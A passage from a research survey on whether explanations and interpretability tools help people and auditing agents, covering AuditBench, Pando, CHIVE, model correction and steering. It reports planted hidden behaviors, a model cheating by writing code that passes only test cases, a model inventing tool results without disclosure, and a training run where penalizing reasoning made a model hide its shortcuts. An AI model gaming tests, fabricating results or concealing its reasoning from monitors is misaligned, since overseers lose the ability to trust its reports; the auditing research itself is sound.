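People may also need practice before they can tell which explanations to believe. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reexamined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. The typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether each decision was right. Participants learned the correct answers as they went along in only ten of the 74 papers.

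When people had explanations but no feedback, pairs of a person and a model did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When people had both, the estimate was positive (g = 0.30), but its interval included zero (−0.18 to 0.48) and it was based on only 24 effect sizes. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. These results would make sense if people need to see many explanations alongside the correct answers to learn to recognize bad ones.

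However, no study in the collection randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies that gave feedback may have used more suitable tasks. Berger and colleagues acknowledge this and call for experiments. Feedback is also hard to provide in some jobs. A loan officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and he never finds out whether the applicants he refused would have repaid.

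### An experiment to separate the theories

These theories are compatible, and each could be right about some tasks. To tell them apart, researchers could give loan officers old loans whose outcomes the lender knows, along with a model's advice. Some officers would get real explanations and others random ones that looked just as good. The researchers would also vary whether the officers could check the model's claims against the original documents, whether they had to decide before seeing the advice, whether they learned the outcome of each loan, and how much useful information they had missed when deciding without help in a pilot study. They would record how often officers accepted the advice when it was right and when it was wrong.

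| Theory | When real explanations should do better than random ones |
|---|---|
| Readers need to check the answer | When officers can see the original documents |
| Readers don't stop to think | When officers have to decide first |
| The task left nothing to add | On loans where officers missed useful information in the pilot |
| Readers had no chance to learn | After officers have seen the outcomes of many earlier loans |
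| Explanations only make the model look competent | Never |

A third group, given only the model's accuracy rate, would show whether real explanations improve decisions more than that rate alone. If explanations raised scores by half a standard deviation under only one of the two conditions, about 500 officers would be enough to detect the difference. If they raised scores by only 0.09 standard deviations under that condition, as in Haag's pooled result, the study would need more than 15,000 officers.

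## Whether explanations help automated agents

Researchers test explanations on automated agents much as they test them on loan officers. They give an agent a task about another model, sometimes with an explanation tool and sometimes without, and the difference in its results shows what the tool added. The agent without the tool must still have everything else, including the chance to question the model. Otherwise researchers credit the tool with findings that a few ordinary questions would have revealed. Agents are easier to study than people in one way, because researchers can restart an agent as often as they like, while a person who has found a model's flaw can't search for it again without remembering the answer.

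Researchers also need to know the right answer, which nobody knows for most real models. They usually solve this by training a flaw into a model and checking whether the agent finds it.

### Searching for planted behaviors

*AuditBench* contains 56 such models, all based on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model. Its developers planted each of 14 behaviors in four ways. Some behaviors are easy to notice, such as constant flattery. Others appear only in certain conversations, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in discussions of policy, or purely positive feedback for researchers from Anthropic. Half the models learned their behavior from conversations that demonstrated it and half from documents that described it. The developers then hardened every model against questioning, half with a weaker method and half with a stronger one.

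The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could hold ordinary conversations with the target in all 13 configurations, and in 12 of them it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and it succeeded if another language model judged that any of them matched the planted behavior. The developers ran each configuration 16 times on each target, for a total of more than 11,000 investigations.

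| What the agent had besides ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many pieces of raw text that the target continued | 58.0% |
| Many conversations in which the target wrote the user's message | 53.2% |
| Many replies that the target had to continue from a given beginning | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Replies from the target after a push toward honesty in its activations | 22.3% |

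The three best tools each use another language model to write 20 or 100 varied prompts, run the target on all of them and return the results, without looking inside the target. This gives the agent a large sample of the target's behavior but no account of what caused it. When agents had to write such prompts themselves, they succeeded in only 34.5 to 35.0% of runs. Part of the gain may come from the amount of data the tools returned, because it did not count toward the 25,000-token limit.

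Five tools used the target's activations: a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle, the logit lens and two kinds of *steering*, which adds a fixed pattern to the activations to change how the model replies. Their average effect depended on how the developers had made the target. With the weaker hardening, they raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents, but only from 33.5% to 34.4% on models trained on conversations. With the stronger hardening, agents did worse with these tools than without them, by 3.5 percentage points on models trained on documents and 3.8 on models trained on conversations.

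Some individual results were much better than these averages. On a model trained on documents, agents found a planted skepticism toward laws that regulate AI in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone. They found it in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose labels about AI governance and criticism of government led them to ask about particular laws, and in 14 with an activation oracle. But they found it in 15 with two of the tools that only generate prompts, so they did not need access to the model's internals. No tool that used activations helped agents find the favoritism toward Anthropic researchers. They found it in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another by having the target model write the user's messages, because it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

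### How agents wasted good evidence

*AuditBench* also tested the tools without an investigation, by giving a language model all of a tool's outputs at once and asking it for ten guesses. Some tools that did well in this test helped the agent little. *AuditBench* calls this the *tool-to-agent gap* and gives three reasons for it.

Agents made poor use of good tools. In two-thirds of the runs where they could have the target model continue raw text, they never did. When agents had to operate this tool themselves, they succeeded about 15% of the time on behaviors that its automated version found reliably. When they could dictate the start of the target's reply, they often chose words that it would probably have written anyway.

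The agents also had trouble telling useful leads from misleading ones. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents that had only conversation. In half of the runs with summaries, the agents used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as a self-preservation motive in the model. They found a habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but found a concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Steering models toward honesty often produced false confessions of faults, which the agents then investigated.

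Finally, agents failed to turn evidence into a hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder returned a feature labeled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became more excitable as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this behavior, but agents mistook it for flattery.

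People fail in similar ways, like the data scientist who saw the planted spike at age 38 and decided that it made sense. The remedy may be easier to apply to agents, though. People disliked the designs that did most to make them stop and think, but a developer doesn't face that obstacle when making an agent's tool run a hundred prompts.

Guo and colleagues used their decision framework to measure a gap of this kind. They trained one language model on toxic online comments and another on harmless ones. Another language model, Qwen3-14B, stood in for the human decision-maker. It received a piece of text, one trained model's continuation of it, and labels for the most important sparse autoencoder features, and had to decide whether the model that wrote the continuation had been trained on toxic comments.

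For an ideal reader, the value of the labels rose up to three features and then leveled off. At that point, the labels alone provided about 96% of the total value. Qwen's accuracy did not change with one or two features. It rose by 0.02 with three, 0.03 with four and 0.04 with five, but remained far below the ideal reader's. An ideal reader would have learned almost nothing new from the fourth and fifth features, yet adding them doubled Qwen's gain, perhaps because a pattern is easier to notice when it appears in several labels.

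Here the reader had the information but failed to use it, so better features would not have helped much. Guo and colleagues suggest training readers instead. But Qwen3-14B is a fairly small model, and a stronger one might have closed much of the gap. Guo and colleagues also did not test random labels as a placebo, which matters because random highlights had produced most of the improvement in their analysis of fake hotel reviews.

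### Predicting a planted rule

*AuditBench* relies on a language model to judge whether a guess matches a behavior. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test, in which agents had to predict a model's decisions. They trained 720 copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, to follow simple rules. A rule might be to decide whether to buy a car based on between one and four of the ten facts listed about it. The agent saw ten of the model's decisions, along with one tool's output on those ten cases, and predicted the model's decisions on 90 others.

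Some of the models had learned to give the true reason for each decision, some a false reason based on facts that the rule ignored, and some no reason. Zhong and colleagues varied this because a tool that looks inside a model can only help if the agent couldn't have learned the same thing by asking. They prove a limit on how much it can help:

0 ≤ Acc(D, V, W) − Acc(D, V) ≤ √( ½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X) )

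Acc is the best accuracy that any predictor could achieve with the information in brackets. D is the set of decisions the agent has seen, V is the model's stated reasons, and W is the tool's output. I is the information that W gives about the model's decision Y on a new case X, beyond what the agent already has. If I is zero, the tool doesn't help an ideal predictor, by the same logic as Guo and colleagues' Proposition 1. If I is 0.02 nats, the tool can raise the best accuracy by at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points.

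| What the agent had besides ten decisions | Model gives no reasons | Model gives true reasons | Model gives false reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Agents did best when they could read true reasons, and did slightly worse with false reasons than with none. *Relevance patching* helped them regardless of the model's description of itself. This form of feature attribution uses gradients, which estimate how much a small change in an input would change the output. Sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and circuit tracing, which maps connections between features inside the network, gave no reliable benefit.

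To find out why, Zhong and colleagues examined what made each tool's scores high or low. For relevance patching, over half the variation in scores depended on whether the rule used the fact in question. For the logit lens, 47% of the variation depended on which fact it was, and only about 2% on whether the rule used it. An agent could therefore use the logit lens to learn that the model represented a car's color, but it would learn hardly anything about whether color affected the decision.

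Zhong and colleagues had a coding agent spend about 25 hours trying to improve the investigator, but it tested 78 variants and gained only one or two points over relevance patching. The whole experiment used a small model and rules much tidier than real ones, and the agents could not choose which cases to see. Zhong and colleagues still consider the weak results worrying because real audits should be harder.

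### Behaviors that nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues built a system called CHIVE to study behaviors that arise without anyone planting them. It works in four steps:

1. The model under study answers each of several thousand prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and flags unexpected behavior.
3. An agent edits the prompt in 10 to 15 different ways. After each edit it collects 30 new answers, and another model counts how often the behavior occurs.
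4. A judge checks whether these experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain animation code that included a function with two parameters, "max" and "min". The function multiplied a random fraction by "max", rounded down and added "min". Given 10 and 2, it returned a whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma described the range wrongly in 26 of 30 answers, typically as 2 to 9. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b" without changing the arithmetic, Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 answers. The original names had apparently misled Gemma about what the function did.

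Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into a test. A second agent, the predictor, reads one conversation and a claim that a certain edit would change how often the behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. It estimates the probability that the claim is true. Claims count as true if the edit changed the rate by 50 points or more and as false if it changed the rate by 15 or less. The researchers discarded everything in between. The false claims are plausible because they come from edits that the first agent had thought worth trying.

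The predictor could make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. It could not run the edit itself, since that would give it the answer. The table shows how often each predictor gave a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, based on 1,294 claims about Gemma. Guessing would score 0.5.

| What the predictor had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
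|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With an activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With a natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With a sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the three predictors, and two of the tools clearly made Gemini's predictions worse. With Opus as the predictor, the tools also did not help on a second target, Qwen3-8B. Karvonen and colleagues tried different numbers of tool calls and had Claude Fable 5 work on improving the instructions overnight, but neither change made the tools help.

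### What the tools' outputs left out

The outputs did affect the predictors' answers. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus changed its answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones. More than four-fifths of these changes were toward predicting that the edit would make no difference. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on the true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on the false ones, so the gains and losses roughly canceled out.

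One case shows how this happened. Gemma had recommended MiniLM as the best small model for a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The claim was that Gemma would stop recommending it if the prompt added that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The descriptions of Gemma's activations contained nothing about the difference between models that generate text and models that don't. Opus inferred that the reminder wouldn't help and correctly lowered its estimate of the probability that the claim was true from 0.50 to 0.25.

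In another case, a user asked what goals streamers set on the site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had not mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. Opus noticed the copying from the conversation alone and gave a probability of 0.56 that a different default would change Gemma's behavior. But the autoencoder's descriptions were full of famous streamers, so Opus concluded that Gemma had chosen xqc because he is one, and lowered its estimate to 0.32.

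The descriptions in the second case were about a relevant subject but gave no hint that the default setting mattered. Karvonen and colleagues found that this was typical. The outputs almost always described both the feature the edit would change and the behavior, but they stated that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). Looser clues appeared for 47% of true claims but also for 30% of false ones, and they gave almost no new information to a predictor that already had the conversation.

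Zhong and colleagues' results with the logit lens look similar, since it also showed which facts the model had represented but not which ones mattered. A printed equation, by contrast, has coefficients that directly give the relationship between input and output, which may be why readable models helped agents in *Agentic-imodels*. If so, agents need to know what an output depends on more than they need to know what a model is representing. The evidence is incomplete, because circuit tracing is meant to show dependence but did not help in *Pando*, and Karvonen and colleagues did not test gradients.

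Another possibility is that activations contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. Bazzani and Mossing tested this in November 2026 by placing a misleading mark next to one option in a multiple-choice question. When Qwen3-8B answered wrongly, a judge read a natural-language autoencoder's description of one activation and decided whether the mark had caused the error. Bazzani and Mossing improved the autoencoder in several ways, such as letting it read many layers at once, which substantially raised most of their scores but not this one. They suggest that activations may hold little of this information, and that the descriptions already include it.

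On other questions the descriptions helped. Qwen3-8B was better at naming a book's historical period or a writer's native language from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. The network had encoded this information but could not report it. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate when it just read the text, so an auditor that capable would gain less from the descriptions.

### How much planted behaviors can tell us

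Karvonen and colleagues contrast their result with what they call clear benefits on planted behaviors. The contrast is smaller than this implies, because in *AuditBench* the tools that used activations helped on one of the four kinds of model, made little difference on another and made results worse on the other two. The tasks also differ. An agent in *AuditBench* has to work out what is odd about a model from few clues, whereas CHIVE's predictor is given the behavior and has to judge one possible cause.

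There is still good reason to expect tools to do better on planted behaviors, because training a model on one narrow thing tends to leave a trace that is active even when the conversation doesn't call for it. For example, if a model has been trained to hide a secret word, an agent can look for a concept that is active just before the model replies but absent from the prompt. This would not have worked for Gemma's mistake about the random numbers, because the misleading names were in the prompt.

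Planted behaviors can also make a tool look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 of the models from *Pando* and found that the training had damaged them. Their scores for general conversation had dropped to 86% of the original model's, and their written reasoning had become easy to tell apart from the original's. Retraining the models on the same rules with a gentler method largely repaired the damage. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most, so the damage may partly explain its poor results in *Pando*. This is only a correlation, and it was clear for just one of the nine tools tested.

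Wang and colleagues then planted biases in medical models and had an agent audit 163 of them. Three tools, including a sparse autoencoder and steering toward honesty, helped the agent discover that a model chose lower doses for Asian patients. When the bias was toward aggressive treatment of young patients, steering made the audits worse. The more often the models mentioned the bias when asked to reason step by step, the better the agent did without any tools (a correlation of 0.79). *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) had already found that how a behavior is trained into a model strongly affects how well tools can interpret the model. A positive result on one set of planted models is therefore weak evidence that a tool will work on another set, and even weaker evidence that it will work on a model with nothing planted in it.

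CHIVE avoids this problem but has other limits, most of which Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge. Anyone who can run a model can test an edit directly, so the task is only a proxy for cases where they can't. The researchers also kept only behaviors with a fairly clear cause that an edit to the prompt could isolate. Nobody knows how well the best possible predictor could do, because some effects may be unpredictable without running the edit. Guo and colleagues would want that figure first, because without it, a score that stays at 0.81 could mean either that the tools are poor or that the task left little for them to add.

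Some researchers defend these tools as a way to generate ideas rather than test them, but Karvonen and colleagues doubt even this use. They took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had led researchers to the cause of a strange behavior. In one, a model had answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. Karvonen and colleagues described each behavior, but not its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, which may have made the guessing easier. The test also starts from behaviors someone has already noticed, and Karvonen and colleagues accept that the tools may be valuable for finding such behaviors in large numbers of conversations.

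### A result that would show a real benefit

The tools matter most for questions that neither the conversation nor a new prompt can answer. Bazzani and Mossing report that Anthropic's researchers used natural-language autoencoders during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 to find cases where the model seemed to be thinking about a grader that neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned. Such findings could be very valuable, but nobody has an independent way to check them.

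A convincing test would resemble these cases but have an answer that the researchers know and the agent can't look up. Bazzani and Mossing come close with office tasks that depend on a broken tool. Qwen3-8B sometimes invents a result without disclosing it, and descriptions of its activations then can include phrases such as "mock license records". Nobody planted this behavior, and the researchers know the result is false because they broke the tool. However, the scores varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing did not use them to compare versions of the autoencoder. They also did not measure whether the descriptions helped an agent.

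Suppose a lender's chatbot tells applicants that it has checked their payment records. The lender's log shows when the database was down and the chatbot must have made the record up. Researchers could divide the cases among four groups of agents that can't see the log. The first group would get only the conversations. The second would also get descriptions of the chatbot's activations. The third would get the conversations and, as a placebo, descriptions taken from unrelated conversations. The fourth would get the conversations without descriptions, but could use the same amount of computing to ask the chatbot further questions.

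If agents with the real descriptions did no better than agents with the placebo, the content of the descriptions would not be helping. If they beat the placebo group but not the group that asked further questions, the tool would work, but an auditor could do just as well by asking more questions. The strongest result would be for agents with the real descriptions to beat all three other groups, on several models and with the best available agent as the reader.

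## Whether explanations can be used to correct and train models

Once someone finds that a model relies on a bad reason, the next step is to change the model. Suppose an attribution shows that a lender's credit model counts applicants' postcodes against them. A person or a program marks the postcode as a bad reason, and the developers retrain the model to stop it using postcodes.

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) describes a case where using explanations to correct a model might have prevented harm. A model meant to prioritize pneumonia patients learned that asthma lowered a patient's risk. Patients with asthma had done well in the data because hospitals gave them better care, so a hospital that followed the model might have stopped giving them that care. More data from the same hospitals would have shown the same pattern, but a doctor who saw an explanation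 of the model's predictions could have objected.

### A penalty on bad reasons

Ross and colleagues put the objection into the model's loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d ( A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ )² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The term before λ₁ is the prediction error, which is large when the model gives a low probability ŷ to the correct class k of example n. The term after λ₂ keeps the model's weights θ small, which is a common precaution. The middle term is new. An annotator sets A to 1 where input d should not matter for example n, and to 0 elsewhere. The derivative is the *input gradient*, so the loss goes up when the model is sensitive to small changes in an input that the annotator has ruled out.

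If every applicant's rent is exactly a third of her income, as in the earlier example, "6 × rent" and "2 × income" give everyone the same score, so the two rules have the same prediction error. If we apply the penalty directly to the score, the gradient for each input is its coefficient. When an annotator marks rent as irrelevant, the rent rule therefore incurs a penalty proportional to 6² = 36 per applicant, and the income rule incurs none. The choice between the rules matters once someone with an income but no rent applies, because they would give her different scores.

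In one test, Ross and colleagues added a gray square to a corner of each picture of a handwritten digit. The shade of the square depended on the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training pictures right but only 55% of the test pictures. The same kind of network got 96% on test digits without squares. When the annotations marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to that level.

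Developers usually choose a setting such as λ₁ by checking accuracy on held-back data, but here those data would contain the same misleading squares. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty is about as large as the prediction error. When nobody knows the bad reason in advance, they train a model, penalize reliance on the inputs it used most, train again, and let an expert choose among the resulting models. One round of this restored accuracy on the digits.

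### Corrections from a person

In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, Teso and Kersting (2018) proposed a method in which a person corrects the model repeatedly during training. The program picks a case and shows the person the model's prediction with a LIME explanation. If the prediction is right but the explanation includes something irrelevant, the person marks it. The program then adds copies of the case to the training data, with the marked part randomized and the correct answer unchanged. For the lender, these would be copies of an applicant's file with random postcodes and the same repayment record. The method works with any kind of model because it only changes the data.

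They tested these copies on pictures of clothing with misleading squares in the corners. Without corrections, a network got 48% of the test pictures right. Adding one altered copy of each training picture raised this to 82%, and adding three raised it to 85%, about the same as with the gradient penalty. However, the corrections came from a program that always marked exactly the right pixels, not from a person.

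Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, tried the approach on a real scientific problem, detecting a leaf disease in sugar beet. Their network almost perfectly classified images taken at many wavelengths of light, but attributions showed that it recognized diseased samples by the nutrient jelly under the leaf. A biologist decided that the background was never a valid reason for a classification, and the researchers retrained the network with a penalty on gradients in the background. They had no test images free of the problem, so they made some by replacing the background with an average color.

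| Test images | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 95% |
| Background replaced with its own average color | 81% | 87% |
| Background replaced with the average color of whole images | 50% | 82% |

The 4-point drop on the original images doesn't necessarily mean the network got worse, because a network can score higher on those images by using the jelly. But the researchers could not get a second network, which received only ordinary color images, to ignore the background completely. After correction, the first network had relied mainly on wavelengths that ordinary images don't record. A penalty can discourage a network from using the wrong features, but it can't add useful information that is missing from the data.

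Schramowski and colleagues say that their approach assumes faithful explanations and correct feedback, and that even scientific experts don't always know the right reasons. In the fake hotel review example discussed earlier, most people would have marked the word "Chicago" as irrelevant, and the model would have lost a valid clue.

### Better explanations with little change in behavior

A gradient penalty changes the model's behavior only if there is no easier way to reduce the penalty. Suppose the credit model deducts 3 points from anyone whose neighborhood has an average income below a threshold. A tiny change in that average would almost never move an applicant across the threshold, so the gradient and the penalty are both zero for nearly everyone. A model that used neighborhood income more smoothly could therefore avoid the penalty by switching to a sharp cutoff, and it might still refuse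 the same people.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (*Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, 2026) tested whether a model's behavior and explanations improve together. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a colored patch in the corner, a type of background that tended to appear with one kind of clothing, or a tint over the whole image. They measured accuracy on images where the shortcut was random.

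Some networks were trained with an extra loss term that pushed their attributions toward the clothing. This increased the share of the attribution on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Other training methods used the outline of the clothing to alter the images, for example by showing the network the clothing alone. These methods raised average accuracy by up to 4.8 points, but improved the attributions less.

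Attributions from gradient-based methods similar to the one in the loss improved most, while those from LIME and SHAP improved less. This suggests that the networks had partly learned to produce good-looking gradients. In one case, a network trained with all the methods combined became more accurate and relied less on the colored patch, and its attributions moved to the clothing. But those attributions did worse on a perturbation test of faithfulness. Dembinsky and colleagues think the explanations shifted toward the clothing more than the network's behavior did.

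These gains are much smaller than the jump from 55% to 96% on the digits, partly because the averages include weak shortcuts that had done little harm. Even so, they may be too optimistic, because the researchers chose the strength of each method by its accuracy on images with random shortcuts, and a developer who had such images would already have a good way to detect the problem. Showing the clothing alone helped much less against the tint, which covered the clothing too.

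*Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) similarly argues that penalizing a model for using the wrong reasons doesn't necessarily teach it the right ones. A credit model that can't use postcodes might use rent instead. The paper recommends that developers who know about a misleading correlation remove it from the data rather than penalize the model for using it.

### From seeing a fault to fixing it

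A faithful explanation doesn't show what to change. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 38.2% of the researchers and practitioners they surveyed had trouble fitting explanations into their work. They argue that most methods reveal something about a model but don't specify which parts of the system people may modify, who may modify them, or how the change will spread.

The postcode example shows why all three matter. A loan officer can perhaps overrule one refusal but has no authority to retrain the model. A developer can remove the postcode and retrain, but this will change the scores of applicants whose files nobody examined. A compliance officer may want a guarantee that two applicants who differ only in their postcodes get the same decision, without knowing how to build that into training. Moshkovitz and colleagues want systems that recognize these roles and turn each person's feedback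 into a permitted change. They suggest, for example, showing people a varied set of counterfactuals and letting them choose the decision logic that suits their goals.

Sparse autoencoders seemed to offer a more direct way to act on an explanation. If a feature represents a concept, a developer could turn the feature up or down without retraining the model. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared this kind of steering with simpler methods. They tried to make two fairly small Gemma models bring up a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while following an unrelated instruction. Another language model gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean:

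score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A reply that gets 2, 2 and 1 points on the three measures scores 1.5 overall, and a reply that gets 0 on any measure scores 0 overall. A method therefore can't do well by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" endlessly.

Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by finetuning. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive, and did worse than a simple method that averages a model's activations on text with the concept, subtracts the average on text without it, and adds the difference to the activations during a reply. Orgad and colleagues would like to see more of these comparisons with ordinary alternatives.

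A later result is more favorable to sparse autoencoders. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used Stack Exchange posts, which users had already tagged by topic, to choose and label features. They looked for features active on posts with a given tag and inactive on others, dropped those with little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches. They set the steering strength separately for each feature, whereas Wu and colleagues had used one strength for all features. With these changes, steering came close to the *AxBench* score for LoRA, a low-compute form of finetuning, but still did worse than prompting.

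Poor labels and settings thus seem to explain part of the original failure. But the new method needs labeled examples, and sparse autoencoders were attractive mainly because they found features without any. Because the method keeps only the best matches, its results show that some features steer well, but not that a developer will find one for a particular fault. Both studies also tested whether a model would mention a topic, not whether it could be made to stop using postcodes.

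### Training models to report on themselves

Developers can also train a model on explanations with the aim of making its account of its behavior more accurate while leaving the behavior itself unchanged. Karvonen and colleagues did this with the experiments from CHIVE. They showed a model one of its own conversations, followed by a claim that a certain edit to the prompt would change its behavior, and the model had to answer yes or no. The researchers knew the right answer because they had run the edit.

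The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 such questions and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. Claude Opus had investigated the small model, so it might simply have learned from a stronger model. To rule this out for the large model, they had it investigate itself.

Both models became much better at predicting how edits would affect behaviors they had not seen in training, including behaviors from a new source of prompts. They did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did from reading the same conversations. The improvement also extended to planted hints, which the training had not covered. The models had to say whether they would have answered differently without the hint. In one test, the hint was the user's opinion about who was in the wrong in a personal dispute. In the other, it was a clue to one of the answers, included in the prompt for an exam question.

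| Model and hint | Said yes when the hint had mattered (before → after training) | Said yes when it had not (before → after training) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 100% → 82% | 100% → 9% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam clue | 99% → 83% | 99% → 53% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 0% → 11% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam clue | 19% → 45% | 1% → 1% |

Before training, the small model answered yes almost every time, and the large one almost never did. Training improved both, but the large model still missed most of the cases where the user's opinion had changed its answer.

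Earlier methods generalized less well. Karvonen and colleagues report that a training method by Hase and Potts (2026) gained 35 percentage points with planted hints but only 2 on more general benchmark questions. Success with planted hints is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to explain itself in general.

A yes-or-no answer has limited value to anyone who can run the edit. An open-ended explanation could be more useful because it might identify a cause that nobody had thought of. Karvonen and colleagues also trained the models to write such explanations. The large model's accuracy at reporting whether a hint had influenced it rose from 59% to 68%, but the small model did not improve. After training, the small model's explanations named the user's opinion as an influence in 84% of cases where the opinion had mattered and 82% of cases where it had not.

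On other behaviors, the new explanations helped weak predictors and misled strong ones. The models had trained on reports of real experiments, which stated, for example, how often an error disappeared when someone renamed a parameter. They learned to write equally specific and confident reports, but the effects they described were often wrong.

The yes-or-no training also did not seem to give the models special insight into themselves. When Karvonen and colleagues trained a different model on the same data about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen3-8B's behavior as well as Qwen3-8B did. A lender could therefore train a separate model to predict its chatbot's behavior and leave the chatbot unchanged. Training the chatbot itself could change its behavior and make the training answers outdated, since they describe the original model. The lender could limit this by adding a penalty for departing from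 the original's behavior. In a preliminary test, such a penalty kept Qwen3-8B's ordinary behavior almost the same but did not make its predictions more accurate.

### Penalties on written reasoning

A model's chain of thought is an especially tempting target for training because readers can often see the model's bad reasons in it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this to illustrate why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

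This was a single accidental run, not a controlled experiment, but it shows a greater danger than the misleading attributions on pictures of clothing. Anyone who looked for shortcuts by reading the model's reasoning would have thought that the problem had shrunk by more than half, and would have been less likely to catch the shortcuts that remained.

### Keeping a check outside the training

Explanations seem safest when they are used to find faults and a separate test is used to confirm the repair. If an attribution suggests that a lender's model relies on postcodes, the lender can remove or randomize them in the training data, retrain the model, and then submit the same applications with different postcodes. If the decisions still change, the fault remains, even if the new attributions look good. The model may now use rent as a proxy for postcode, so the lender should also compare results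 for whole neighborhoods.

An explanation that was part of the training objective is no longer independent evidence that the training worked. A different explanation method is a somewhat better check, but only a test of behavior can show that the behavior has changed. Rewards for self-explanations are safer when they depend on the measured result of an edit rather than on how convincing the explanation is. Even then, such rewards cover only the kinds of influence that researchers can test.

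Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers planted the faults and a program supplied perfect corrections. The sugar beet study is an exception, but there the same simple instruction to ignore the background applied to every image. None of these studies measured how many mistaken corrections a model can receive before it gets worse, or how a correction affects cases the annotator never saw.

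It is also unclear how much explanations contribute to a repair. A useful experiment would give several teams the same credit model, with a fault that arose naturally, and show explanations to only some of them. All the teams could inspect the model's errors and change its training data. The researchers would then test the repaired models on new applicants from places where the old pattern no longer holds. If the teams without explanations did just as well, a lender would do better to spend its money on more varied data.

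## Whether an automated reader can stand in for a person

An experiment with rival teams of developers, or with 15,000 loan officers, would take months and cost a great deal. A language model can read the same explanations overnight, then read them in another format the next day. Some researchers therefore evaluate explanations with language models instead of people, assuming that whatever helps the model would also help people. A lender might go further and have a language model read explanations for its loan officers day to day, so that they see only a summary. The lender would then have to ask whether an officer can take responsibility for a decision without having read the reasons for it.

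### The same test for people and language models

Hong and Roth, in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave people and automated readers a prediction test like Mayne and colleagues', using yes-or-no questions. Readers predicted the model's answers first without its explanations and then with them. In one case, the model had answered that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley. Readers had to predict whether it would still say no if someone modified the Oscars to match the size, shape and weight of real pins. The model had explained that Oscars and pins differ in shape, weight and purpose, which doesn't make clear whether its answer would change.

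Two language models, GPT-3.5 and the stronger GPT-4.1, served as judges and read explanations by three models. The explanations raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by about 0.30 on average and GPT-4.1's by about 0.15. Chains of thought helped about as much as justifications written after the answer.

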